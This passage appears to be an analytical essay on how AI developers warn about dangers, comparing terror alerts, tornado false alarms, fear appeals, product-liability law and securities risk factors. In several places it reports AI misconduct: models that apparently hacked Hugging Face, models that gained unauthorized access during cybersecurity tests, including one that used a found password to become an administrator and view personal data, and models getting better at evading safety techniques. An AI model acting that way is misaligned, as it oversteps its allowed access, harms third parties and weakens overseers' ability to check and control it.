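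The results are much weaker evidence about forecasts and general calls to prepare, because none of the experiments tested a warning about a future danger that offered no remedy. Researchers chose flaws with known fixes and compared notices with silence or with other notices. Even the least detailed messages told recipients that something was wrong with their own website or network. If most owners ignore an email about their own website, a developer shouldn't expect many to act on a forecast about computers in general.

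However, the experiments could have missed some benefits of a general warning. Researchers mostly wrote to technical or general contact addresses and watched for a few weeks. They would not have noticed a board that approved a larger budget after reading the news, as some Australian boards may have done after the Mythos announcement. A scan also can't detect that a hospital has begun planning a three-year replacement.

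For encryption, a deadline that others enforce may matter more than the wording of any notice. Hennig and colleagues describe an experiment in which Zeng and others notified some of the websites using Symantec certificates that browsers were about to stop trusting. Within 40 days, 90% of the sites had dealt with the problem, and those that received a notice did no better than those that didn't. Chrome's plan to reject certain P-256 certificates puts similar pressure on certificate authorities, which have to replace their keys whether or not the NSA's warning convinced them.

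## Whether vague warnings wear out attention and trust

Most owners in the notification experiments received only one or two messages. People who follow AI news have heard a long series of warnings since 2025, and no published study appears to have measured how this has affected their willingness to respond. Li and colleagues' emails had no significant effect on a problem operators already knew well, which is a discouraging hint. Governments and weather services offer better evidence because they have warned the same people for years.

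### Five colors

In March 2002, six months after the September 11 attacks, the US government introduced a color-coded scale for terrorism risk. Government Executive's *Terror alert system is too vague, congressional researchers say* (2003) listed the levels as green (low), blue (guarded), yellow (elevated), orange (high) and red (severe). The White House defined risk as a combination of how likely an attack was and how bad it would be, but never said how much of either an orange alert required. The American Psychological Association objected that words like "high" and "severe" mean different things to different people.

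*Color Bind* (2007), by the political scientists Shapiro and Cohen, reviewed the US color-coded terrorism alert system. By mid-2007 the national level had never dropped below yellow, so people learned nothing new from yellow. The government had raised the level to orange eight times, sometimes for only part of the country. In no case did it end the alert because police had broken up a terrorist cell.

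The notice issued with an orange alert in May 2003 listed possible targets, including nuclear plants, dams, gas stations, trains, bridges, tunnels and financial institutions. It also suggested that businesses consider installing caller ID.

For *Homeland Security* (2004), GAO asked federal agencies, states and territories about this alert and two others. The 26 agencies and 43 states and territories that replied generally said they had not received specific information about the threat or guidance on what to do, and that this made it harder to choose protective measures. Many had first heard about the alerts from the media. Most of the federal agencies already operated at a high level of security, so they had few measures to add during an orange alert. Their extra costs for the first two alerts were less than 1% of their homeland security funding for the year.

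State and local officials responded less over time. Police in Phoenix worked 12-hour shifts during the first orange alert, in September 2002, but not during later ones. Utah raised its own alert level the first time and then stopped, citing the lack of specific information. In 2003, 73% of Americans could name the current alert color, but only 9% said they had changed their routines because of the alerts. Officials had told the public to carry on as usual, so the 9% figure doesn't prove that people had stopped listening.

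Trust fell too. In February 2003 officials lowered the terrorism alert level to yellow, partly so that they could raise it when the Iraq war began without going to red. By August 2004, 40% of Americans thought that increases in the level were at least partly political. Shapiro and Cohen cite research finding that terrorism warnings raised President Bush's approval rating by almost three percentage points. So even an official who issued an alert for good reasons looked self-interested, as an AI company does when it warns about its own product.

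It is hard to say how much of the decline was due to vagueness, because many towns also had to pay for extra policing themselves, and the evidence that they lost confidence is mostly anecdotes and interviews. The Congressional Research Service's *Post-9/11 National Threat Notification Efforts* adds the complaint that officials sometimes seemed to raise the level based on speculation rather than new information.

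### A replacement that stayed silent

In April 2011, the U.S. government replaced its color-coded terror alerts with the National Terrorism Advisory System. Each new alert was supposed to describe the threat in as much detail as officials could safely release, recommend steps, and expire on a stated date. The Heritage Foundation's *Orange You Glad the Terror Color Code was Abolished?* welcomed the practical measures.

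Putting an expiry date on a warning limits the damage from a false alarm, because recipients know when they can stop taking precautions and officials have to justify any extension. The August 2026 open letter on cyberdefense had no expiry date.

But the new system's higher standard had a drawback. Grossman (2015), in *The Problem of Warning*, noted that the system had issued no alerts since it began. That period included the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing. In December 2015 the government added "bulletins" about general trends, which officials could issue without evidence of a specific plot. This brought back nonspecific warnings, but with advice and an end date.

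### The Helsinki warning

On December 5, 1988, a caller told the US embassy in Helsinki that someone would bomb a Pan Am flight from Frankfurt to the United States within two weeks. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) alerted airlines and embassies, and the embassy in Moscow posted the warning for its staff. On December 21 a bomb destroyed Pan Am Flight 103, whose route had begun in Frankfurt, over Lockerbie, Scotland, killing 270 people. Investigators concluded that the call had been a hoax and its resemblance to the attack a coincidence. Many of the victims' relatives were nonetheless angry that embassy staff had been able to change their plans while other passengers had not been told about the warning.

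Congress responded with a law in 1990. The current version, the U.S. Code's *Information about threats to civil aviation*, requires guidelines on when to tell the public about a threat. Officials decide case by case. They must consider how specific the threat is, how credible the intelligence is, whether they can counter the threat, and whether publicity would expose their sources. They must also consider whether to cancel the flight instead, and whether passengers and crew could do anything to protect themselves. The FAA (1991) followed with a rule on notifying flight and cabin crews.

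Specificity and credibility need separate tests because a warning can have one without the other. The Helsinki caller named an airline, a route and a period, enough detail that a passenger could have booked another flight, but had apparently made the warning up. OpenAI's December 2025 forecast was credible but not specific.

The law also addresses the complaint about Moscow by allowing officials to warn selected travelers only if the threat is specific to them. Officials may still tell an airline first, since the airline can search the baggage and protect everyone on board. The same distinction would be useful for AI. A developer that tells a software maker about a flaw helps all of that company's customers. If it told only its favorite customers to stop using the software, it would be warning selectively, as the Moscow embassy did.

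### How one false alarm affects the next warning

Shapiro and Cohen explain the loss of trust with Bayes's rule, the method behind the earlier hospital example. A recipient has to learn an issuer's false alarm rate from experience.

Suppose a hospital starts with a 5% chance of an attack and should replace a system if the chance exceeds 10%. It knows that a developer catches 80% of real threats, but it is unsure of the developer's false alarm rate. It thinks there is an 80% chance that the rate is 30% and a 20% chance that it is 60%, which gives an average of 36%. A warning therefore raises the chance of a real threat to 10.5%, so the hospital replaces the system.

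Suppose the threat turns out not to exist. A developer with the 60% rate was twice as likely as one with the lower rate to issue that false alarm, so the hospital's confidence in the lower rate falls from 80% to 67%. Because of this one false alarm, the hospital correctly calculates that the next warning raises the chance of a real threat to only 9.5%, and ignores it.

Trust can also recover. If the developer gives no warning in the next period and no threat appears, the hospital's confidence in the lower rate rises to 78%, because a developer with that rate stays silent more often. A new warning would then raise the chance to 10.3%, and the hospital would act again. A developer that always has a warning in force can't regain trust this way.

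This assumes that the hospital can tell whether a threat was real. An alert that scares off an attacker looks like a false alarm, so even a successful alert can reduce trust in the issuer, as Shapiro and Cohen point out. Weather services have less of this problem because their warnings don't prevent tornadoes.

Broad alerts have another weakness in their model because the chance of an attack is divided among all the possible targets. A 50% chance that someone will attack one of 100 similar hospitals is only a 0.5% chance for each. Naming the target fixes this for one hospital, but the other 99 may relax, and the attacker may then choose one of them.

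### Tests of the cry-wolf effect

The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz ran the classic experiments on false alarms, collected in the 1984 book *Cry Wolf*. Breznitz told volunteers to expect an electric shock, called it off and then threatened them again. Physical signs of fear, such as a faster heartbeat, were weaker the second time. In some versions, volunteers heard three warnings over three minutes and could protect themselves at any time before the shock. Most of those who did so acted as soon as the first warning began. Breznitz studied fear and protective action separately because a person can be less frightened and still take cover.

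In Carnation, Washington, a dam alarm went off falsely so many times that residents stopped evacuating. In Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms*, the mayor describes driving to the evacuation site each time and finding that "nobody's coming up."

Tornado warnings allow larger tests, because about three-quarters of those in the United States are false alarms and the share varies from place to place. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared tornadoes from 1986 onward, adjusting for factors such as storm strength. Where the share of false alarms was one standard deviation higher, they estimated 12 to 29% more deaths and 14 to 32% more injuries. However, they could not observe whether people had ignored the warnings.

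Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, interviewed residents within about a month of a tornado warning in their county. Their estimates imply that where the share of false alarms was ten percentage points higher, the odds that a resident did anything in response to the warning were about 18% lower. But 65% of respondents thought false alarms were rare in their area, and their impressions predicted neither the real rate nor their own behavior, so it is unclear how the real rate could have influenced them. Counties with many false alarms may differ in some other way that explains the result, and Trainor and colleagues urged "significant caution."

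In a larger study, *Cry Wolf Effect?*, Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) surveyed more than 4,000 adults in the southeastern United States. Neither the actual share of false alarms among a county's tornado warnings nor the number of warnings predicted whether people took protective action. People who believed false alarms were more common were more likely to act. But the average share of false alarms in respondents' counties was about 87%, and roughly 30% of respondents lived where every recent warning had been false. With so few people from places with accurate warnings, the survey was poorly suited to detecting whether accuracy makes a difference.

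### Fewer false alarms or a stated probability

LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) controlled the false alarm rate in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*. Students played road managers who chose each night whether to spend $1,000 on salt or risk a $5,000 penalty if the road froze. A computer program advised them when to salt, and the probability of frost at which it gave this advice differed between groups.

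| Program advised salt at | Nights with advice, out of 60 | False alarms | Frosts missed, out of 18 | Cost of always obeying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 38 | 0 | $56,000 |
| 20% | 45 | 29 | 2 | $55,000 |
| 30% | 30 | 18 | 6 | $60,000 |
| 40% | 15 | 8 | 11 | $70,000 |

Students made worse decisions when the false alarm rate was very high or very low. Moving from the 20% rule to the 30% rule did not significantly change their decisions or how often they followed the advice. That isn't surprising, since the share of advice that was false fell only from 64% to 60%.

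Showing students the probability of frost alongside the advice helped more. They followed the advice more often and made better decisions, even though the program was wrong just as often. *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?*, which used a similar game, also found that flat recommendations to take precautions were more vulnerable to the cry-wolf effect than stated probabilities. Giving both a recommendation and a probability kept most of the benefits of each. Explaining how the probabilities led to the advice was not a good substitute for giving the numbers.

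An AI developer could therefore reduce the damage from false alarms by giving a probability. If it says there is a 20% chance of a serious attack and none happens, it hasn't clearly been wrong.

US forecasters have tried to reduce false alarms by raising their threshold for issuing a tornado warning, but this also made them miss more tornadoes and give people less time, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*. Narrowing the area a warning covers often works better. *The Time Cost of Tornado Warnings and the Savings with Storm-Based Warnings* estimated that when warnings covered whole counties, Americans spent 234 million hours a year under them, worth $2.7 billion. Forecasters now warn a smaller area around the storm's path. AI developers could similarly say which industries or systems a warning concerns, even if they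 can't say what the attack will be.

### Why the results differ

Some of the disagreement comes from differences in what people learn after an alarm. Breznitz's volunteers knew that no shock had come, and people in Carnation could see that the dam had held. But the weather service doesn't tell residents afterward that a tornado warning was false. Someone who saw dark clouds and heard of damage in the next town may think the warning was right. In Trainor and colleagues' interviews, many people described a false alarm as a justified mistake.

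People are also likely to lose patience with warnings sooner when responding to them is more disruptive. Sheltering in a bathroom for half an hour is a nuisance, but leaving town is much more disruptive.

People can also check a tornado warning by looking outside or turning on the television, while readers of an AI developer's warning usually can't check it. The terrorism alerts, which the public couldn't check either, are probably the closer comparison, though the evidence about them is much weaker than the evidence about tornado warnings.

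### True warnings that nobody can use

False alarms and useless warnings can both lead people to stop listening, but they need different remedies. If the threat doesn't exist, the issuer has to become more accurate. Greater accuracy wouldn't help if the warning is true but gives its recipients nothing new to do. Most of the agencies GAO surveyed would have had little to add to their precautions during an orange alert even if every alert had been correct.

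Psychologists have studied a similar problem in fear appeals, which are messages that try to change behavior by frightening people. In 1965 Howard Leventhal, Robert Singer and Susan Jones gave Yale students booklets about tetanus and urged them to get a free shot. Some students also received a plan, which consisted of a campus map and suggestions for fitting the visit into their week. About 28% of the students who received the plan with a frightening booklet got a shot, compared with 3% of those who received only the frightening booklet. Making the booklet more frightening did not change how many students got a shot. But none of the students who received the plan without a frightening booklet got a shot, so fear also contributed.

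Later reviews disagree about whether frightening people without telling them what they can do is harmful. Kim Witte and Mike Allen concluded in 2000 that strong fear appeals produced the most defensive reactions, such as denial, when people doubted they could do anything about the danger. Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues reviewed 127 articles in 2015 and found that messages worked better when they told people what they could do, but saw no evidence that messages without this advice backfired. Most of this research is about health, and the studies rarely repeat the same warning for years.

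Schneier (2009), in *Modifying the Color-Coded Threat Alert System*, argued that an alert is "ineffective" if it creates dread "without giving people anything to do in response." This claim is too strong for a mixed audience, because a warning that is useless to the public may still persuade a board to release money. But it is a good reason not to aim such a warning at the public.

Shapiro and Cohen suggested fixing the color code by having the federal government agree in advance with states, cities and companies on what each would do at each level. A change of color would then set off a plan they had helped to write. AI developers already tie their own safeguards to capability thresholds in this way. A hospital association could agree with OpenAI on what its members would do when a model reached "critical" for cybersecurity. Those hospitals could then act on the announcement even if it contained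 no extra detail about the model.

### How accurate the developers have been

By OpenAI's own account, its forecasts have been accurate so far. Axios reported that OpenAI warned of bioweapons risk in June 2025 and in July released ChatGPT Agent, which it rated "High" for that risk. OpenAI also forecast High hacking ability in December 2025, then gave GPT-5.3-Codex that rating in February 2026 and rated Astra "critical" in September.

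These successes only weakly confirm the forecasts, because the company that made the forecasts also wrote the definitions and decided when its models had met them. OpenAI gave ChatGPT Agent a High rating as a precaution, and said it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm. The rating shows that OpenAI was worried enough to add safeguards, but it doesn't show that the model had the ability OpenAI had forecast.

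Outsiders can't infer much from release decisions either. In December 2025, Axios described "critical" as the level at which a model is unsafe to release publicly. By the following September, according to Axios, OpenAI was preparing to release Astra broadly despite its critical rating, with limits on its strongest hacking abilities. The release may be safe if those limits work, but a reader relying on the earlier description would not have expected it.

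Anthropic has made at least one forecast with a rough date. In July 2023 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told a US Senate subcommittee that within two to three years, AI could greatly increase the number of people able to carry out a large-scale biological attack. In May 2025 Anthropic added stronger safeguards to its Claude Opus 4 model because it could no longer rule out that the model would give meaningful help with biological weapons. This supports the forecast somewhat, but being unable to rule out such help falls well short of showing the large increase Amodei said was possible.

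There is no clear public case of OpenAI or Anthropic forecasting a dangerous capability that then failed to appear. The warning about GPT-2 comes closest, since OpenAI found no malicious use of the versions it released before the full model. Few of the other warnings could have been proven wrong, because a company that warns about "upcoming models" without giving a date can always say it meant a later model.

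Even a dramatic event may not settle whether a vague warning was correct. When OpenAI's models inadvertently hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, they showed the kind of ability OpenAI had predicted. Because the forecast was imprecise, a supporter could fairly say it came true, and a critic could fairly say it failed, since readers had been preparing for criminals and spies rather than an accident at OpenAI.

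### Making a vague claim checkable

The simplest improvement is to state a date and a probability. OpenAI could have written in December 2025 that it saw an 80% chance of a High cyber model by the end of June 2026. Forecasters often grade such statements with the Brier score, which is the square of the gap between the probability and what happened (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it didn't). Lower scores are better. An 80% forecast scores 0.04 if it comes true and 0.64 if it doesn't, while someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. One result proves little, but a few dozen would show whether a developer's forecasts were better than always saying 50%.

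The forecast also needs a test that outsiders can run or observe, such as a named set of hacking challenges, because "High capability" depends on OpenAI's judgment. But a company can train its models to do well on a particular test, and a high score may then overstate their abilities.

A developer that must keep its findings secret can still prove later that it had them. It writes them in a document and publishes only the document's hash, or digital fingerprint. After a fix is available, it releases the document so that anyone can compute the hash again and compare the two. A match shows the document hasn't changed, because nobody knows a practical way to produce a different document with the same hash. Anthropic's April 2026 technical post about Mythos Preview included hashes for flaws it couldn't yet describe.

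The document has to contain a long random string as well as the finding, or outsiders could guess its contents. If a laboratory published the hash of the sentence "P-256 is weak," anyone could put the name of each common algorithm into the same sentence and hash it until one matched.

Hashes could have helped answer a question left over from December 2026 about exactly when the laboratories found the encryption weaknesses. A hash published on the day of a discovery would prove that the developer had written its report by then, but not that the report was correct. A dishonest company could also publish hashes of many contradictory predictions and reveal only the one that came true, so developers should number their hashes and commit to reveal what every one of them encodes by a fixed date. Hospitals can't act on a hash in the meantime, but it can later help people decide whether to believe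 the next warning.

Outside confirmation works sooner. Britain's cybersecurity agency had confirmed the encryption discovery before the laboratories described it. An expert who has seen the evidence can vouch for the finding and say roughly how serious it is without publishing the evidence. The best confirmation comes from someone who tested the finding independently and gains nothing from the alarm. That person must also be free to disagree with the developer, as OpenSSL's outside testers did in 2022, and to say so publicly.

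## How liability shapes what companies warn about

A developer that publishes dated, checkable warnings leaves a record of what it knew and when, which a plaintiff could later use in court. Saying too little also carries legal risk. US law therefore gives companies reasons both to keep quiet and to overwarn, issuing so many warnings, or such broad ones, that readers miss the important ones.

### The duty to warn

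American courts can hold a seller liable for a well-made product that came without an adequate warning. State law governs most of these cases, but many courts draw on the American Law Institute's 1998 *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*. Under its rule, a product is defective if reasonable warnings could have reduced a foreseeable risk and leaving them out made the product "not reasonably safe." Sellers don't have to warn about obvious dangers, such as the sharpness of a knife. They also can't rely on a warning if they could reasonably have designed the danger out.

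A seller that learns of a danger after the sale has a narrower duty to warn. It must warn only if the risk is substantial and justifies the burden of warning, if it can identify and reach people who probably don't know about the risk, and if those people can act on the warning. Threat-intelligence analysts applied a similar standard to Anthropic's GTG-1002 report.

The duty to warn fits criminal misuse badly. A drill maker warns the person using the drill, who has good reason to heed the warning. When a spy uses an AI model to break into a chemical company, the user is the attacker, and no label on the model would protect the company.

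### Why sellers overwarn

Suppose an extra line on a label costs a seller $1,000, and leaving it out could lead to a $10 million judgment. The seller should add the line if it thinks the chance of that judgment is above 0.01%. For the hospital in the earlier example, replacing a system was worthwhile only if the chance of an attack was at least 10%. Sellers therefore have reason to warn about many dangers that are too unlikely for any reader to act on, and these warnings take up readers' attention.

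After an accident, a plaintiff's lawyer can also easily write a warning that would have covered it. In many states, judges presume that the user would have obeyed that warning, so the plaintiff doesn't have to prove it.

Some judges have resisted demands for longer warnings. In *Cotton v. Buckeye Gas Products* (1988), a worker burned by propane from used cylinders argued that the labels should have said more. A federal appeals court ruled against him, reasoning that each extra item on a label "dilutes the punch of every other item." But such rulings only help sellers willing to risk a trial. Courts rarely penalize a company just for warning too much, so a cautious lawyer will still add the extra warning.

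A general warning can protect a seller if it tells users what to do. In *Hood v. Ryobi America* (1999), a man removed the guards from his new saw, and the blade flew off and injured him. The manual and labels told users to keep the guards on but didn't say that the blade could come off without them. Another federal appeals court held that the warning was adequate, because anyone who followed it would have been safe.

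Asbestos makers lost *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973) even though some of their products carried warnings. These labels said that inhaling asbestos in excessive quantities over long periods "may be harmful" and advised workers to avoid breathing the dust. The court found that this gave no idea of the danger, which included fatal cancers, and called the advice "black humor" because insulation workers had no way to avoid the dust.

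Most AI developers' forecasts are more like the asbestos labels than the saw manual. They would probably be a weak defense in court, even if the developers had a duty to warn anyone.

### Whether an AI model is a product

Courts haven't settled whether these rules apply to AI models. In 1991 a federal appeals court ruled on a lawsuit by two mushroom hunters who needed liver transplants after relying on an encyclopedia. It held that the ideas in a book were not a product, so the publisher was not strictly liable. AI developers can argue that a chatbot's answers are ideas too.

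In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, let claims of defective design and failure to warn go ahead against Character Technologies, whose chatbot app a 14-year-old had used before his death. She treated the app as a product to the extent that the claims concerned its design rather than the ideas it expressed. The ruling was preliminary, and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before any appeals court reviewed it.

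More cases are under way. Matthew Platkin, a former attorney general of New Jersey, sued OpenAI in March 2026 on behalf of a Pennsylvania woman who blamed severe psychiatric illness on long conversations with ChatGPT (Redmond, 2026, *Former AG Platkin sues OpenAI over ChatGPT mental harms*). The plaintiffs' general argument is that a company that knows its system can be hazardous in foreseeable use should face the ordinary rules on negligent design and failure to warn (Explore New Jersey, *Former New Jersey Attorney General Matt Platkin Takes OpenAI to Court*). Separately, a group of state attorneys general has asked 13 companies for clearer warnings to users and for procedures to recall unsafe products, according to Morristown Minute.

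All of these concern chatbots that allegedly harmed their users or people close to them. A hospital attacked by criminals who used an AI model would have a harder case, because the hospital never used the model and the developer would say that the criminals caused the harm.

Some influential people speak as if the matter were settled, but their views don't bind courts. Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, wrote in September 2026 that big AI companies bear product liability for their models. David Sacks, the presidential adviser who had accused Anthropic of fear-mongering, agreed, according to 凤凰网's *白宫科技顾问抨击美AI巨头* (2026), a Chinese account of a Bloomberg interview. He added that companies shouldn't ask for immunity from liability in return for making their products safe.

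The European Union has gone further by passing strict liability rules, which start on December 9, 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). The rules explicitly treat software, including AI, as a product, and an injured person doesn't have to prove that the maker was careless. According to the directive's preamble, a warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe, so European sellers gain less from overwarning. Only individuals can claim, so the rules wouldn't help a hospital or a water utility.

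### Proposition 65

California has decades of experience with generic warnings. Under Proposition 65, which voters passed in 1986, businesses with ten or more employees must give a "clear and reasonable" warning before knowingly exposing anyone to a chemical on the state's list. The list covers chemicals that cause cancer or reproductive harm and now has more than 900 entries.

The penalties make overwarning almost inevitable. A business that fails to warn can owe up to $2,500 a day for each violation. Private groups can sue and keep a quarter of the penalty, plus their lawyers' fees. The business must then prove that the exposure was low enough to need no warning, which can take expensive testing. A warning sign costs a few dollars, and the law sets no penalty for posting one unnecessarily.

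Signs appeared in hotels, parking garages and coffee shops. For many years, a typical sign said only that the premises or product contained a chemical known to the state to cause cancer. Customers couldn't tell which chemical it was, how much was present, or whether leaving would reduce the risk. In 2018 a judge ruled that coffee sellers had to warn about acrylamide, which forms when beans are roasted, because they hadn't proved they qualified for an exemption. The following year, state officials concluded that coffee posed no significant cancer risk and exempted it.

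Proposition 65 changed behavior mainly among manufacturers. Researchers from the Silent Spring Institute and the University of California, Berkeley, interviewed people at 32 manufacturers and retailers. In 78% of the interviews, people said the law had led their company to reformulate products. Companies wanted to avoid the label, the lawsuits or both. This evidence is self-reported and comes from a small group, but it is consistent with a 2024 study by Kristin Knox and colleagues, which found that levels of several chemicals in people's bodies fell after California listed them, both in California and in the rest of the country. Other regulations may explain part of the fall. There is much less evidence that shoppers used the warnings to choose safer products.

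A warning can reduce risk without informing its readers if the company would rather remove the danger than announce it. For this to happen, the company must be able to remove the danger and must dislike giving the warning. AI developers often don't mind giving general warnings, because these can also advertise the model.

California later tried to make the notices more informative. Under rules that took effect in August 2018, a business had to name at least one chemical in its standard warning to be sure the warning complied. But the rules also allowed a short version for product labels that named none, and many businesses switched to it. State officials complained that some used it as protection against lawsuits without knowing whether their products exposed anyone to a listed chemical. A rule that took effect in January 2025 requires the short version to name a chemical too, but businesses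 may keep using the old wording until 2028.

When a warning has to name a chemical, the business must first find out what the product contains. This makes careless warnings more expensive, although the name doesn't tell shoppers how dangerous the product is. Legislators could do something similar for AI by requiring a developer that warns about "upcoming models" to name the test result behind the warning. Such a rule would be harder to apply to the December 2026 encryption findings, where even the name of the algorithm could have helped attackers.

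A court can also stop a warning that would do harm, as the California Supreme Court did in 2004 for nicotine patches and gum. Nicotine is on the Proposition 65 list, but federal drug regulators feared that the state's warning, though true, would lead some pregnant women to keep smoking instead of using these products. The court ruled that the regulators' wording took precedence.

### Risk factors in share offerings

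US securities law has a similar problem with generic warnings. A company selling shares to the public must list the main risks of the investment, called "risk factors". The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) discourages listing risks that could apply to any company and makes companies put any they do include at the end, under a separate heading. But investors can sue over a false statement or an important omission in the registration documents without having to show that the company meant to mislead them, so lawyers tend to list everything.

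Karen Nelson and Adam Pritchard found in *Carrot or Stick?* (2016) that, before the SEC made risk factors compulsory in annual reports, companies at greater risk of being sued disclosed more of them, updated the wording more often and used more readable language. The gap narrowed once every company had to disclose risk factors. This is some of the best evidence that liability changes what companies warn about, and here it seems to have made the warnings better as well as longer.

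In *The Benefits of Specific Risk-Factor Disclosures* (2016), Ole-Kristian Hope, Danqi Hu and Hai Lu studied whether detail matters to investors. They used software to count specific items in the risk sections of annual reports, such as names, places, dates and sums of money, and divided the count by the length of the section. The market reacted more strongly to reports with more specific risk sections, and analysts were better able to assess the companies' underlying risk. The researchers adjusted for many other features of the companies and reports, but companies with real news may have had more specifics to give. Their measure also counts details such as place names even when they aren't useful to readers.

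A vague risk warning gives a company little legal protection once the risk has become real. In 2021 a federal appeals court let investors sue Alphabet, Google's parent, over its warnings about privacy and security failures. The investors alleged that Alphabet had described such failures as only possible when it already knew of a flaw in its social network, Google+, that exposed users' data. An AI company that writes "our models could cause harm" after an incident risks a similar lawsuit.

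### Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic's prospectus became public on October 26, 2026. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, counted 93 pages of risk factors in the 335-page document, compared with 38 in SpaceX's filing. Anthropic's risk factors run to 69,800 words. Meta's had 15,600, according to Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*.

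Anthropic wrote that advanced AI systems could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity," particularly if people misused them or let them operate with great autonomy, and that they could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention." *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a more unusual warning, that a catastrophic incident might exceed what any single insurer, "and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate," could cover. Anthropic also told investors that its ability to measure whether its models behave as intended "may decline" because the models have become better at getting around some safety techniques.

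These statements are about as general as the ones in its blog posts. Mills reports one much more specific disclosure in the filing, that four Anthropic models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. One of them used a password it had found to become an administrator, then changed settings and viewed someone's personal information. The Alphabet ruling gave Anthropic a good legal reason to describe these events instead of calling them a possibility, though we can only guess whether its lawyers had the ruling in mind.

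Readers disagreed about how candid Anthropic's prospectus was. The State of AI argued that Anthropic had been able to talk about existential risk for five years with few consequences, but that a prospectus is different because the company is liable for what it says there. That liability is mostly for omissions, so a long list of dangers shows that Anthropic was careful rather than that it thought each one likely. Jay Ritter, a specialist in share offerings, told CBS News that companies commonly disclose a sprawling set of risks (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*).

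The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought Anthropic had played the danger down "quite a lot." He noted that Anthropic mentioned existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and concluded that it wanted to sound as much like a normal company as possible.

A prospectus is also written for potential investors. Ortutay quotes several passages in which Anthropic describes a danger and then how it could hurt the business. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complained that the filing said little about the risks to everyone else. An investor alarmed by the list can choose not to buy shares, but a hospital that reads it has no similar way to opt out of an attack.

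Investors were eager to buy. The offering raised a record $81.3 billion in November, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. The warnings may still have lowered the price, since nobody knows what the shares would have sold for without them.

OpenAI's wording isn't available for the same comparison because the company filed its paperwork confidentially in June, according to ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026).

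### Warnings as evidence of knowledge

On November 12, 2026, four nonprofits, including the consumer group Public Citizen, filed suit in San Francisco against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business. They asked a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). Platkin filed this case too.

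The plaintiffs rely on California's unfair competition law, which lets courts stop unlawful business practices. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices the plaintiffs object to, including deploying systems that hack other people's computers and deploying systems that can escape their developers' control. The plaintiffs also call the companies' conduct a public nuisance and say they have had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat.

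The plaintiffs use the companies' own warnings against them. They quote OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying in 2015 that AI "will probably most likely lead to the end of the world," and cite Amodei's 2025 estimate of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly." The companies hadn't filed responses by November 13, and no court had ruled on the claims.

Neither remark identifies a defect in a product. Altman made his before ChatGPT existed, and Amodei was talking about the future of AI in general. The quotations show that the leaders took the danger seriously, but the plaintiffs must still prove that a particular practice is unlawful. A dated internal report that a model had escaped its test environment, followed by a decision to release the model anyway, would be far stronger evidence.

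A cautious lawyer might conclude that executives should stop speculating about the end of the world. The lawyer might also conclude that the company should be careful about publishing specific findings, because specific knowledge is what a plaintiff most needs to prove. This second precaution would make warnings vaguer just where recipients need detail.

Staying silent also carries legal risks. Plaintiffs can demand internal documents, so a company that says nothing may still have to hand over its test results. A jury that finds the company hid a known danger may award punitive damages, which are extra sums meant to punish. Federal rules of evidence also protect some late warnings, since a plaintiff generally can't use a warning added after an accident to prove that the company should have given it earlier. California courts, however, don't apply the state's version of that rule to strict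 product liability claims.

The company could avoid learning about the danger. In Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell's model in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (2012), a duty to disclose helps consumers if companies already know the risks. But it can also discourage companies from investigating, because they would have to disclose bad news that they could keep quiet under a voluntary system. AI developers can't avoid testing entirely, because they need to test their models to sell them, but they could test less for hazards such as help with weapons.

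A company that warns of a danger may face one lawsuit for continuing development and another for agreeing with its rivals to slow down. In September 2026, plaintiffs accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of illegally agreeing to slow AI development, according to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). They argued that a slowdown could harm paying subscribers.

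Lawsuits may already affect what developers do. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and in September the state asked a judge to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight. Bot Mutiny relays a Reuters report in which OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models after Florida's filing, until it had more safeguards in place. Pausing training is a much larger step than issuing a warning, though OpenAI may have had other reasons for it.

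### What developers now have to report

Legislators can get around some of these incentives by making reports compulsory. California, New York and the European Union have each done so.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 1, 2026 | Due on January 1, 2027 | Since August 2, 2025, for general-purpose models |
| Who must report incidents | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | The largest developers of such models | Providers of models with "systemic risk," presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
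| Incidents go to | The state's Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; a voluntary code sets 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Detail | Date, why the incident qualifies, a short plain description, and whether it involved internal use | Similar to California's | Relevant information and possible fixes; the code adds the harm, the chain of events and the cause |

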